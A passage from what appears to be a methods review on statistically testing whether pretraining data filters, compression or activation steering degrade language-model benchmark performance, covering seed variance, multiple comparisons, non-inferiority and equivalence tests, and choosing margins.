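Most papers use several benchmarks, which makes "no significant drop" harder to interpret. If a researcher runs seven independent tests at a threshold of 0.05 and no true differences exist, the chance of at least one significant result is 30%. Researchers usually respond by requiring stronger evidence from each test. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the seven needs a p-value below 0.007.

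Correcting for multiple comparisons is sensible when the author wants to claim an improvement, because it makes a false claim less likely. When the author wants to claim that nothing was lost, it makes the desired result easier to get. In the running example, the correction raises the minimum detectable effect from 3.4 to 4.3 points, and the power to detect a true drop of 3.4 points falls from 80% to 54%. More comparisons raise the minimum detectable effect further. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which examines language models as substitutes for survey respondents, compares 37 models in 666 pairs with 100 observations each. Correcting for all the pairs raises the minimum detectable effect from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. *evalci* reanalyses a ranking of nine models on MMLU and corrects for all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking are then not significant.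 This is a good reason to distrust the order of those neighbours, but it does not show that they are equally good.

Leaving out the correction for multiple comparisons doesn't fully solve the problem, since one marginal drop among many benchmarks may well be chance. Reporting every difference with its interval avoids this problem better than sorting results into significant and non-significant.

Small drops on several benchmarks can together be strong evidence that a model is worse overall, even when none is significant alone. Suppose a changed model scores 1.5 points lower on each of seven benchmarks, each with 1,000 questions, and the two models disagree on 15% of the questions. The p-value for each benchmark is about 0.22. The average drop is also 1.5 points, but its standard error is only 0.46, so its p-value is about 0.001. An author could still truthfully write that no benchmark showed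 a significant drop.

Altman and Bland describe a case in which treating non-significant results as evidence of no effect delayed a useful medical treatment. Only 5 of 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs after heart attacks found a significant benefit, but together the trials showed a 22% reduction in mortality. Something similar may be happening, on a much smaller scale, with the filtered model of Tice and colleagues, which scored below the baseline on five of seven benchmarks and tied on the other two after rounding. If the direction of each difference were random, all five would point the same way about 6% of the time.

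Averages can also hide changes that cancel out. In 145 of Singh's 1,707 comparisons, each covering one model on one task, the compressed copy had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those 145 it got different questions right. In the most extreme case, the compressed model lost 34 correct answers and gained 34 others on a set of 198 questions. This does not prove that it lost a capability. A model that gives two answers nearly equal probability can switch between them after a tiny change to its parameters, and such switches should go in both directions.

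Offsetting gains and losses matter more when the lost answers are concentrated in one subject. If 100 of 1,000 questions are about chemistry, and a filter makes the model lose ten correct answers there but gain ten elsewhere, the overall score stays the same while the chemistry score falls by 10 points. Testing chemistry separately would help, but with 100 questions and the same 15% disagreement, the test would detect a drop of that size only 73% of the time. A developer who expects harm in a particular subject therefore needs many questions on that subject, however large the whole benchmark is.

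### When a null result is informative

When an experiment would very probably have found a drop, failing to find one is good evidence against it, as the bottom row of the likelihood table shows. The slogan about absence of evidence is therefore too strong if taken literally. The strength of the evidence depends on how narrow the confidence interval is and where it lies. Altman and Bland (2004), in *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, criticise a trial whose authors concluded that removing the adenoids does not prevent ear infections, even though the interval was compatible with an absolute reduction in risk of 18%. The conclusion would have been reasonable if the interval had excluded any reduction large enough to justify surgery.

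Lin (2026), in *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, shows that a comparison that is uninformative on a small set of questions can be moderately informative on a larger one. He tested whether choosing video frames more cleverly helps a model answer questions about long videos. On 900 questions, the gain was 1.2 points, with an interval from −1.7 to +4.1. This null result makes a gain of 5 points unlikely but leaves open a gain of 2 or 3. Experiments on 200 questions, a common size in that field, would have had a minimum detectable effect of 8.3 to 10.4 points. Of the random 200-question subsets he drew from the full set, 35.8% reversed the direction of the result.

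Large benchmarks can give much stronger evidence. Suppose a filtered model scores 0.2 points below its baseline on 14,000 MMLU questions, and exactly one of the two models is right on 15% of them. The 95% confidence interval for the change in score runs from −0.8 to +0.4 points, and the observed drop is about 16 times more probable if the true drop is zero than if it is 1 point. A developer would have good reason to believe that this model lost less than a point on questions like these.

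A paper can also reasonably argue that a small filter on an unrelated subject is unlikely to do much harm. But most of the confidence then comes from what people already know about filtering, and the paper should give those reasons instead of presenting a weak test as the evidence.

Even the precise MMLU result applies only to the two models that were trained. If scores also varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, as in the earlier illustration, the interval for the difference between the two recipes would run from about −3.0 to +2.6, and a 1-point capability loss would again be plausible.

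## How much do scores move when only the random seed changes?

The earlier examples assumed a standard deviation of 1 point. Ten repeated training runs of a 7-billion-parameter model suggest that this is too high for a large benchmark such as HellaSwag, where the standard deviation was about 0.1 points, and too low for very small benchmarks, where it reached 2 points. Researchers report larger swings with smaller models, and occasionally a run becomes unstable and ends up much worse than the others.

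### Where the variation comes from

A new seed changes the initial parameters and the order of the documents, and the new order can also change which texts appear in the same training sequence. For *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) used software that shuffles documents before packing them into fixed-length sequences, so every seed produced sequences that no other run contained.

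The score also depends on which checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) the developer chooses, because scores go up and down between neighbouring checkpoints even near the end of training. Finally, the score depends on which questions the benchmark happens to contain.

Keeping the data order fixed probably doesn't remove half of the seed variation, because a change to either the initial values or the data order is enough to send training down a different path. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, trained several models with different seeds and averaged their predictions, which helps because each model learns something the others miss. Changing only the initial values, or only the data order, gave most of the benefit of changing both. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, reproduced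 a more extreme result with image classifiers, finding that changing a single bit of the starting parameters can cause as much variation in predictions as a new seed, although this depends on how long training lasts.

The earlier formula for the variance of a difference between two data recipes had one term for runs and one for questions. With the disagreement rate d in the question term, it becomes

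variance of the difference ≈ 2σ²/k + d/n.

Again, k is the number of runs per arm and n is the number of questions, while σ is the standard deviation between seeds on a benchmark with unlimited questions. The question term is accurate enough for one run per arm but slightly too large for several, because averaging over runs also reduces some of the disagreement.

Extra questions don't reduce the run term, so they soon stop helping. Suppose σ is 1 point, the disagreement rate is 15% and each arm has one run. The minimum detectable effect is then 5.2 points with 1,000 questions, 4.1 with 14,000 (about the size of MMLU) and 4.0 with unlimited questions. The calculation in the previous section left out the run term and gave 0.9 points for MMLU. That figure is correct for comparing two particular models, but far too low for comparing two recipes if σ is 1 point.

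### Measurements from repeated runs

Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, trained ten models with the 7-billion-parameter design of Llama 2, an open model from Meta. The runs used the same 210 billion tokens in the same order and differed only in their initial parameters. The table gives the spread of scores at the end of training. For comparison, the last column gives the question-sampling error of a single score, calculated from the average score and the number of questions.

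| Benchmark | Questions | Average score (%) | Standard deviation across seeds (points) | Question-sampling standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| MMLU, cloze format | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 76.9 | 0.39 | 0.98 |
| MMLU, lettered options | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.49 | 0.37 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 4.1 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.87 | 1.43 |
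| AGIEval (human exams) | 2,546 | 23.4 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | 11.9 | 1.75 | 2.53 |
| COPA (cause and effect) | 100 | 78.8 | 2.04 | 4.09 |

Seed variation was smaller than question-sampling error on seven of the nine tests. The exceptions were AGIEval and MMLU with lettered options, where the models scored close to chance. A model that has not learned to use the letters may favour one of them regardless of the question, so its score would depend on which letter it favours. That would explain why scores on the same MMLU questions varied four times as much across seeds with letters as in the cloze format. Madaan and colleagues recommend the cloze format for comparing pretraining choices at this scale.

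Ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If scores follow a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the ARC-Challenge standard deviation runs from 0.6 to 1.6 points. The spread changed little as the models improved during training, which gives some reason to expect a similar spread in longer runs.

van der Wal and colleagues studied much smaller models but more of them. They trained ten at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, on a corpus of 300 billion tokens, and concluded that language modelling is "largely stable". This agrees with the remark by Tice and colleagues that training is surprisingly stable across seeds. But on four of the eight benchmarks every model scored no better than chance, so similar scores there say little about stability. On the other four, two of the ten runs at 410 million parameters did much worse than the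 rest. They were also the only two of the fifty with "loss spikes", which are sudden jumps in prediction error during training.

Even stable runs often chose different answers to the same question. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 when two models agree as often as chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. Between seeds, κ settled at about 0.5. On a test with four options, all chosen about equally often, chance agreement is 25%, so a κ of 0.5 means that two runs choose the same answer on about 62% of questions and different answers on the other 38%. The disagreement rate is lower than 38%, since two different answers can both be wrong, but it could easily exceed the 15% in the earlier examples.

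Allen-Zhu (2025) reports more noise in *Physics of Language Models*, which compares model designs by training models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, a common scale for university research. He found that changing the initialisation or data shuffling can move benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 points, and that gains of about 2 points are often due to chance. Many published comparisons rely on gains of that size.

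Fine-tuning can be noisy too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports an experiment that repeated LoRA fine-tuning with different seeds but the same documents, settings and benchmark. The variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error that papers usually quote, whereas in most rows of the table above it is smaller. A short extra stage of training is therefore not necessarily more repeatable than pretraining. This matters for studies such as Brazilek and Tidmarsh's, which also used LoRA and had only one run per arm in some experiments.

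Held-out loss seems to vary little between seeds. Kim and colleagues trained models of up to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens and fitted a curve to their held-out loss to estimate the loss of an infinitely large model. The estimate was 3.43, and it varied by at most 0.02 across three seeds. Averaging the predictions of many 300-million-parameter models lowered the corresponding estimate to 3.34, a drop more than four times as large as the variation across seeds. Because these estimates are extrapolated, the 0.02 is only a rough guide to how much the held-out loss of a single trained model would vary.

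### Late checkpoints as a substitute for repeated runs

Most developers cannot train ten models to measure σ, but they usually save many checkpoints of the one they train. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (*Signal and Noise*, 2025) tested whether variation among late checkpoints could substitute for seed variation. They trained twenty 1-billion-parameter models, ten with different initialisations and ten with different data orders, using about 23,000 GPU hours.

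Across benchmarks, the variation between runs was closely related to the variation among the last checkpoints of a run, with an R² of 0.82 for runs with different initialisations and 0.86 for runs with different data orders. (R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for.) A benchmark whose score varies a lot near the end of training is therefore likely to vary a lot between seeds too.

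This makes late checkpoints useful for identifying noisy benchmarks, but less reliable for estimating σ. The correlation would be just as high if seed variation were always twice as large as checkpoint variation, or half as large. Heineman and colleagues also averaged each run's last 20 checkpoints before comparing seeds, which removed much of the checkpoint noise from the seed figures. Checkpoints from one run also share their initial parameters and nearly all their training, so their spread doesn't include differences the seed caused early on.

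Late-checkpoint noise shrinks in larger models but persists. Heineman and colleagues measured it in OLMo 2, the predecessor of the Olmo 3 models. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation among the last 30 checkpoints was 2.1% of the score in the smallest model and 1.4% in the models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. At a score of 65%, 1.4% is about 0.9 points. On GSM8K, the standard deviation fell from 15% of the score in the smallest model to 5% at 7 billion parameters and 2% at 32 billion.

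### Why estimates of seed variation differ

Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing ranges with standard deviations. Heineman and colleagues report that ARC-Challenge scores covered a range of 1.7 points over the final 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model. The range of 30 independent draws from a normal distribution averages about four standard deviations, so the standard deviation would be only about 0.4 points. For ten draws, the range averages about three standard deviations. If the swings of 2 to 4 points that Allen-Zhu describes are gaps between the best and worst of about ten runs, the standard deviation would be between 0.6 and 1.3 points, which is close to what Madaan and colleagues measured on ARC-Challenge.

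Averaging over benchmarks makes seed variation look smaller. If the seed's effects on HellaSwag, PIQA, GSM8K, ARC-Challenge, AGIEval, cloze MMLU and SIQA (a test of social common sense, with a standard deviation of 0.51) were independent of one another, the average of all seven scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, a quarter of the figure for ARC-Challenge alone. A paper could correctly report that the average barely moves between seeds while single benchmarks move by a point or more, so the average's standard deviation should not be used as an error bar for any one benchmark.

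Some designs that save compute also understate the variation. A researcher might train one model 90% of the way, then finish it three times with different data orders. The three models share most of their training, so they will probably resemble one another more than three models trained separately from the start. Their spread is a fair error bar for a change made in the last 10% of training, but it is too small for a filter applied from the start.

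A standard deviation describes failed runs badly. At 410 million parameters, eight of the runs by van der Wal and colleagues scored close together and two scored far below them. Someone who had trained only two or three of the eight would have estimated a small σ and had no warning that a run could fail. Over all fifty runs, the failure rate was 4%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1% to 13%. At a 4% rate, a comparison with one run per arm has about an 8% chance of including at least one failed run. These failures were visible in the training curves, so a developer with a single run can check its curve for spikes, and a paper that claims no capability loss should show the curves for both arms.

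### Does a lucky run have more ability?

Two runs can score differently without differing in ability. Jordan trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs, repeating each training setup 60,000 times. With the longest training setup, accuracy on the 10,000 test images had a standard deviation of 0.15 points across runs, and the best run beat the worst by 1.4 points. When he split the test images in half, the runs in the top quarter on the first half scored only 0.02 points above average on the second half, so almost none of their advantage carried over.

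Jordan attributes the variation to borderline images. One test image might be classified correctly by 36% of runs and another by 61%, and getting the first right has almost no bearing on getting the second right. Each run in effect tosses a separate weighted coin for every image. This model predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points for the longest training, close to the observed 0.149. Jordan estimates that the variance in accuracy would be about 20 times smaller on an unlimited supply of similar images than on the test set.

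The same calculation can be applied to language benchmarks. If two runs of one recipe disagree on a share d of n questions, independent coin tosses produce a standard deviation between runs of

√(d/(2n)).

For ARC-Challenge, with 1,165 questions and 15% disagreement, this gives 0.80 points, close to the measured 0.87. Disagreement rates of 6% on PIQA and 3% on HellaSwag would account for the whole spread on those tests. These rates are low compared with those of the smaller models in van der Wal and colleagues' study. Quite possibly, then, the ten 7-billion-parameter models hardly differed in ability on these tests, and borderline questions caused nearly all the variation.

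If some of the seed variation in the table comes from borderline questions that would have gone the other way with a new seed, adding the full standard deviation to the question term counts those questions twice and makes the error bar too wide. The disagreement rate between the baseline and the changed model already includes them. The σ in the formula should include only real differences in ability between seeds, which may be much smaller.

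But Jordan names exceptions, some of which closely resemble pretraining. When he trained for only 4 passes over the images instead of 64, the coin-toss model predicted a standard deviation of 0.22 points but the actual one was 0.56, so most of the variance came from real differences between runs. Language models also usually make few passes over their data, seeing most of it only once or a few times. Real differences also appeared when the test data came from a different source than the training data, and exam questions are quite unlike most web text. A third exception was unstable training, as in the two failed runs at 410 million parameters.

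Adding questions to a benchmark does not reduce noise much when a small change in the model moves many answers in the same direction. Heineman and colleagues used AutoBencher, which has a language model write questions from Wikipedia articles, to make a benchmark of about 30,000 questions. Even if every answer were an independent toss of a fair coin, the score would have a standard deviation of only 0.3 points. Across the last 30 checkpoints of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the standard deviation was 1.3% of the score, or roughly 0.7 points, so many answers must have changed together. A random subset of just 300 ARC-Easy questions had less checkpoint noise than the whole AutoBencher set.

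Jordan's result is therefore a good reason not to treat every difference between seeds as a difference in quality. It also makes a single stable run per arm more informative than the raw spread of scores suggests. Papers still need to report question-sampling error, because borderline questions affect every score on a finite benchmark. The result also doesn't show that σ is negligible for a particular language model. Researchers would have to check that, for example by testing whether the runs that do well on half the questions also do well on the other half.

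### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose σ is 1 point and the benchmark is long enough that question-sampling error is negligible. If the researchers know σ from earlier work, the minimum detectable effect with k runs per arm is 2.8 × √(2/k) points, or 4.0 points with one run per arm. If they have to estimate σ from their own runs, they need a t-test, which requires a larger difference because an estimate from a few runs may be much too low. With three runs per arm, the minimum detectable effect is then 3.1 points.

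| Runs per arm | Minimum detectable effect, σ known to be 1 point | Minimum detectable effect, σ estimated from these runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 points | Cannot be estimated |
| 2 | 2.8 | 5.7 points |
| 3 | 2.3 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

A study with two runs per arm that estimates σ from scratch has less statistical power than a study with one run per arm and a reliable σ from elsewhere. Borrowing σ is therefore sensible in a small study, as long as it comes from a model of similar size, tested on the same benchmark in the same format. The borrowed figure is uncertain too. If ten runs give an estimate of 1 point, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 1.8 points. At 1.8, the minimum detectable effect with one run per arm would be 7.1 points instead of 4.0.

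The number of runs needed grows with the square of σ. Detecting a 1-point drop takes 16 runs per arm when σ is 1 point, which would cost about $1.1 million at the $35,000 per model that Tice and colleagues estimate. When σ is 0.4 points, roughly the PIQA figure, three runs per arm make the error from run-to-run variation small enough, and at 0.12 points, as on HellaSwag, one run is enough. Choosing a benchmark with little seed variation can therefore save far more money than any other design decision, provided the benchmark is also sensitive to changes in the capability in question.

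These figures make some single-run results more credible than they first appear. With 15% disagreement and one run per arm, adding all the seed variation that Madaan and colleagues measured raises the minimum detectable effect from 1.1 to 1.2 points on HellaSwag, from 2.5 to 3.0 on PIQA, and from 3.2 to 4.7 on ARC-Challenge. The filtered models of O'Brien and colleagues are about the same size as the models in the ten repeated runs. If their training was equally stable, their HellaSwag and PIQA results are almost as informative about the recipes as about the particular models.

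The same reasoning makes it harder to dismiss the large drops that Tice and colleagues found. PIQA fell by 11 points when they added alignment documents throughout training. If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.39 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.55 points, and the drop is 20 times that. The comparison is imperfect because they tested their models after post-training and changed the data order as well as the documents. But even if the standard deviation across seeds were three times as large, the drop would be almost seven standard deviations of the difference.

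A failed run could still produce a drop of that size, but the model with misalignment documents also fell, by 12 points on PIQA, so both runs would have to have failed. Two failures would occur in about one in 600 pairs at the overall rate of 2 in 50, and in about one in 25 at the rate for the 410-million-parameter models. Something the two arms had in common more likely lowered the scores, although the drop did not recur on the filtered corpus.

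Their GSM8K results are less certain. If late-checkpoint noise were 5% of the score, as in the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, it would be nearly 2 points at the baseline's 35%. Two single runs would then typically differ by 2 to 3 points, so the 2-point gains in some arms are very weak evidence of improvement. The fall from 35% to 24% in the arm that combined filtering with alignment documents is about four times the typical difference. It is probably real, but a second run of that arm would provide better evidence than testing on another thousand arithmetic problems.

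## How does one show that a drop is smaller than a stated margin?

To show that a drop is smaller than a stated margin, a researcher can start by assuming that the data change caused a drop at least as large as the margin. If the data are too weak to reject that assumption, the claim is unsupported. A test for a difference instead starts by assuming that the two models are equally accurate, and a researcher with little data usually ends up keeping that assumption.

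### Reversing the null hypothesis

Write Δ for the changed model's true accuracy minus the baseline's, so that a drop is negative, and m for the margin. A non-inferiority test has

null hypothesis: Δ ≤ −m

alternative: Δ > −m.

In the earlier example with 1,000 questions, the changed model scored 1.5 points below the baseline, with a paired standard error of about 1.55 points. Suppose the margin is 5 points. If the true drop were exactly 5 points, an observed drop of 1.5 would be 3.5 points better than expected, or 2.25 standard errors. A result at least that good would occur only 1.2% of the time, so the researcher can reject the null hypothesis and claim a drop of less than 5 points. With a margin of 2 points, the observed drop is only half a point better than expected. The p-value is then 0.37, so the researcher can't claim a drop of less than 2 points.

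An equivalence test also has to rule out a gain of m points or more. The usual method, two one-sided tests (TOST), adds a second null hypothesis, Δ ≥ +m, and the researcher claims equivalence only after rejecting both.

A confidence interval gives the same answer with less work. At the 5% level, a researcher rejects a large drop when the estimate minus 1.645 standard errors is above −m, and rejects a large gain when the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors is below +m. These two limits are the ends of the 90% confidence interval, so the researcher can claim equivalence when the whole interval lies between −m and +m. In the example, the interval runs from −4.1 to +1.1 points, which supports equivalence within 5 points but not within 4. Non-inferiority requires only that the lower end be above −m.

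With a 90% interval, the chance of a false claim is at most 5%. The interval misses the true value 10% of the time, and half of those misses are too high and half too low. Only one kind of miss can lead to a false claim, because the true difference cannot be both a large drop and a large gain. Drug trials usually use a stricter level of 2.5% for non-inferiority, which corresponds to the lower end of the 95% interval.

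### Why non-inferiority usually fits

Developers who filter a corpus want to know whether the model got worse. If the model improved by 3 points, an equivalence test with a margin of 2 points would fail, but a non-inferiority test would pass. The non-inferiority test also needs fewer questions.

An equivalence test makes sense when a gain in capability would also be a problem. For example, a researcher might compare two models to see whether training on alignment documents improves behavior. If the model trained on those documents is also more capable, the better behavior might come from the extra capability, so the researcher needs to show that neither model is much more capable than the other. An equivalence test also suits a paper that describes capabilities as "unaffected", because a large gain would contradict that description as much as a large drop would.

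### Four possible results

A test for a difference and a test for equivalence can each succeed or fail, which gives four combinations. The table shows an example of each, with a margin of 2 points and a disagreement rate of 15%. The last column gives the number of times each combination occurred in Singh's 1,707 comparisons, each between a compressed model and its original on one task. These counts follow from his totals for each test.

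| Result | Questions | Observed change (points) | 95% interval, for a difference | 90% interval, for equivalence | Comparisons with this result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No significant difference, equivalent | 14,000 | −0.2 | −0.8 to +0.4 | −0.7 to +0.3 | 110 |
| Significant difference, equivalent | 14,000 | −1.0 | −1.6 to −0.4 | −1.5 to −0.5 | 11 |
| No significant difference, equivalence not shown | 1,000 | −1.5 | −3.9 to +0.9 | −3.5 to +0.5 | 1,207 |
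| Significant difference, equivalence not shown | 1,000 | −3.0 | −5.4 to −0.6 | −5.0 to −1.0 | 379 |

Papers that report only "no significant difference" merge the 110 comparisons that support equivalence with the 1,207 that settle nothing.

Failing to show equivalence does not show that the drop exceeds the margin. In the last row, the true drop could be 1 point or 5. Showing an unacceptable capability loss would require the whole interval to lie below −2, as it would if the changed model had scored 5 points lower on the same 1,000 questions.

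A difference can be both significant and equivalent when the experiment is precise enough to measure a small effect. In *NOLLI*, a benchmark of logic puzzles in English and Korean, Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) gave models 900 pairs of puzzles that differed only in language. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 4.8 points higher in English (p = 0.01) but also passed an equivalence test with a margin of 10 points. The reported p-values imply a 90% interval of roughly 2 to 8 points. Three other models also passed, with smaller differences that were significant without correction for multiple tests.

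Choi and colleagues chose the margin in advance. They had designed each difficulty level of the benchmark to produce a target accuracy, with a tolerance of 10 points, and they used the same tolerance to compare languages. That margin is reasonable for checking that translation leaves a puzzle about as difficult as it was. It would be far too wide for a claim about pretraining data, because the 4.6-point fall in average score that Tice and colleagues found would count as negligible.

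*PRISM* (Bonás, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) tested whether adding a fixed vector to models' internal activations could change how often they make harmful requests to software tools. With Llama 3.1 8B, this reduced the share of unsafe responses from about 70% to 43%. On 914 ordinary tool-use tasks, the model failed 35 that it had previously completed and completed 12 that it had previously failed, so accuracy fell by 2.5 points. From those two counts, the paired formula gives a 90% interval of −3.7 to −1.3 points. The intervention almost certainly made the model worse at using tools, but by less than 5 points.

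When choosing how strong to make the vector, Bonás and colleagues rejected any strength that lowered accuracy by more than 5 points on a separate set of 86 tasks. This rule resembles a non-inferiority test but does not account for uncertainty. If the two versions of a model disagree on 10% of 86 tasks, even an observed drop of zero has a 90% interval that extends to a drop of 5.6 points. The researchers applied the same 5-point limit to rates of malformed or truncated output, and they note that passing those checks does not establish non-inferiority.

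### Equivalence claims for compressed models

Compression is the closest precedent for claims about pretraining data, because developers often say that compressing a model hardly reduced its quality. Singh preregistered a 2-point margin and applied it to all 1,707 comparisons. The median disagreement rate was 12%, which is 5.4 times the median net difference of 2.2 points. Every changed answer widens the interval, even when gains and losses cancel, so nearly equal scores can still be weak evidence that two models are equivalent.

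Volunteers made the collection's older compressed copies, mostly from models released in 2023, and one vendor made the newer ones from Llama 3.1 models with 8 to 405 billion parameters. From the older copies to the newer ones, median disagreement fell from 13.7% to 4.8%, and the share of comparisons that passed the equivalence test rose from 4.9% to 17.2%. The share that showed neither a difference nor equivalence also rose, from 69% to 78%. Gentler compression produces fewer significant drops, but many comparisons still use too few questions to establish equivalence.

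Singh then examined published claims that a compressed model performs about as well as its original. He collected 17 from research papers, official model descriptions and vendors' documentation, and excluded one because the recorded quotation did not appear in the source. None of the remaining 16 included a margin set beforehand. Ten used only words such as "negligible", and six gave a number that described the result. None of the sources released the answers to individual questions on the benchmarks behind the claim, so no outsider could run the paired test.

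The number of questions was less of a problem. Of the eleven claims that gave enough information for a calculation, ten had used enough questions for a margin of 2 points. The other, from the paper that introduced the compression method GPTQ, used 1,838 questions when the calculation called for 2,010. That required number depends on the disagreement rate, which Singh had to estimate from other models. Like the compression papers, the five pretraining studies discussed earlier did not state a margin to test against, though several used benchmarks large enough for a useful non-inferiority test.

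Sixteen claims are too few to estimate how common these omissions are across the field. Language-model agents extracted the details of each claim in two separate sessions. Singh resolved their disagreements by rereading the sources, but no second person checked the results. Others can easily verify the central finding, though, by looking for a stated margin in the 16 documents.

In another experiment in the same paper, Singh compressed four models with GPTQ and with a rival method, AWQ. Both methods use a sample of text to decide how to store the parameters, so he repeated the comparison with five random samples. He used two benchmarks, and in five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, the better method depended on the sample. An equivalence test on one pair of compressed models would therefore be weak evidence about the methods themselves. Similarly, a test on one pair of trained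 models would be weak evidence about their data recipes, so the standard error for a claim about recipes has to include variation between training runs.

### How many questions an equivalence test needs

For a disagreement rate d and margin m, Singh calculates the required number of questions as

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × d/m².

The calculation assumes that the true difference is zero. With d set to 14%, the median for MMLU in the collection of compressed models, the formula gives 2,164 questions for a margin of 2 points. Because the formula squares the margin, a margin of 1 point requires four times as many, or 8,656.

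A benchmark's difficulty affects the number of questions needed only by changing how often the two models disagree. GPQA is harder than MMLU, but compressed models disagreed with their originals on only 4.8% of its questions, so showing that a drop is smaller than 2 points takes 749 questions. The GPQA Diamond subset is still far too small for this.

The formula needs a correction for two-sided equivalence. Singh describes it as giving 80% power, but that is true only for non-inferiority. The term 0.84 leaves a 20% chance that the estimate will fall too low for the test to succeed. An equivalence test can also fail because the estimate is too high, and with a true difference of zero this happens another 20% of the time. The power is therefore about 60%. To reach 80%, the chance of failure on each side has to be 10%, which means replacing 0.84 with 1.28:

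n = (1.645 + 1.28)² × d/m².

This correction increases the required number of questions by about 39%. The appendix that derives the formula explains the choice of 1.645 but not 0.84. Singh remarks that detecting a difference takes more questions than showing equivalence at the same margin, but the correction reverses this. On MMLU with a margin of 2 points, detecting a difference takes about 2,750 questions and showing equivalence takes about 3,000. His verdict that ten claims had used enough questions still holds, because all ten far exceeded the requirement.

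The table applies both formulas to three disagreement rates.

| Disagreement rate | Non-inferiority, 2 points | Equivalence, 2 points | Non-inferiority, 1 point | Equivalence, 1 point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 773 | 1,071 | 3,092 | 4,282 |
| 14% | 2,164 | 2,998 | 8,656 | 11,990 |
| 30% | 4,637 | 6,423 | 18,548 | 25,692 |

The bottom row is probably the most relevant to pretraining. A compressed model is a slightly damaged copy of the original, but two separately pretrained models probably disagree on more questions, as the low agreement between van der Wal and colleagues' seeds suggests. Question counts based on compression are therefore probably too low for a model pretrained separately on filtered data. At 30% disagreement, a margin of 1 point requires 18,548 questions, more than the roughly 14,000 in MMLU.

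A data change in a short, late stage of training is an intermediate case, because the two models share most of their training. Researchers can measure the disagreement rate on a pilot set of questions before deciding how many more to use. They can also measure it between two finished models, because the rate does not show which one scores higher.

These counts all assume no true difference. If the changed model is slightly worse, a non-inferiority test has to distinguish the true drop from the margin, so m in the formula becomes the margin minus the drop. With a margin of 2 points and a true drop of half a point, the MMLU requirement rises from 2,164 to about 3,850 questions. With a true drop of 1 point, it rises to about 8,660. A true gain of half a point lowers it to about 1,390. Researchers who expect a small drop but choose their sample size assuming none will often fail to show that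 the drop is within the margin, even when it is.

### Choosing the margin

A developer has to decide how much capability loss is acceptable from the model's intended use, because no statistical formula can determine it. A drop of 2 points means one more wrong answer in every 50 questions. If the original model is right 60% of the time, the drop raises its error rate from 40% to 42%, a relative increase of 5% that most users would not notice. If the original model is right 95% of the time, the same drop raises its error rate from 5% to 7%, a relative increase of 40% that could matter a great deal to someone who relies on the answers without checking them.

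A developer can also base the margin on the usual gap between competing data recipes. A developer who would switch recipes to gain a point on a benchmark can't consistently call the loss of a point negligible. Allen-Zhu points out that published comparisons between model designs often rely on gains of about 2 points. A 2-point margin would therefore let a data change cancel an improvement that other researchers considered worth publishing. By this standard, the 2-point margin in Singh's audit is fairly permissive, and he calls the audit a weak test for that reason. A developer could instead state the margin as extra compute, such as the drop that 2% more training would recover, but would then need to convert scores or held-out loss to compute.

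Drug trials suggest an upper limit for the margin. When a trial tests whether a new drug is "not much worse" than an established one, the margin must be smaller than the established drug's advantage over a placebo, since otherwise a drug with no effect could pass. Trial designers often require the new drug to keep at least half of that advantage. For a multiple-choice benchmark, guessing takes the place of the placebo. The unfiltered baseline of Tice and colleagues scored 66% on PIQA, where guessing gives 50%, so keeping at least half of that 16-point advantage would limit the margin to 8 points. This is an upper limit rather than a recommended margin, and an 11-point drop exceeds it.

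A non-inferiority result is informative only if the baseline scores above chance by several times the margin. The 7-billion-parameter models of Madaan and colleagues averaged 25.9% on MMLU with lettered options, less than a point above guessing. With a margin of 2 points, a model that had lost all measurable ability on MMLU could still pass the non-inferiority test.

Small losses can also accumulate. Suppose a developer makes ten data changes in a row, each of which lowers the model's true score by 0.9 points, and compares each new model with the one before. Each loss is within a margin of 1 point, so all ten changes would pass with enough evaluation data, yet the final model would score 9 points lower than the first. Drug researchers worry about the same problem when each newly approved drug becomes the standard for the next trial.

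A developer can limit the total loss from several changes by always comparing with the original recipe, or by dividing a total allowance among the changes. If four changes share an allowance of 2 points equally, each has a margin of half a point and needs 16 times as many questions as a 2-point margin would, or about 34,600 on MMLU at 14% disagreement. It is usually better to test all four changes together against the original recipe, because that comparison measures the total loss directly and can use the full 2 points.

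A benchmark's resolution is a bad reason for choosing a margin. With 15% disagreement between the models, a non-inferiority test on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond has 80% power only if the margin is at least about 7 points. A researcher who chooses 7 points because the benchmark supports nothing smaller can test the claim, but a developer probably doesn't care about it. Singh suggests using more questions, openly choosing a wider margin, or reporting the interval without claiming equivalence. If nobody would accept a 7-point drop, only using more questions or reporting the interval helps.

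### Margins chosen after the results

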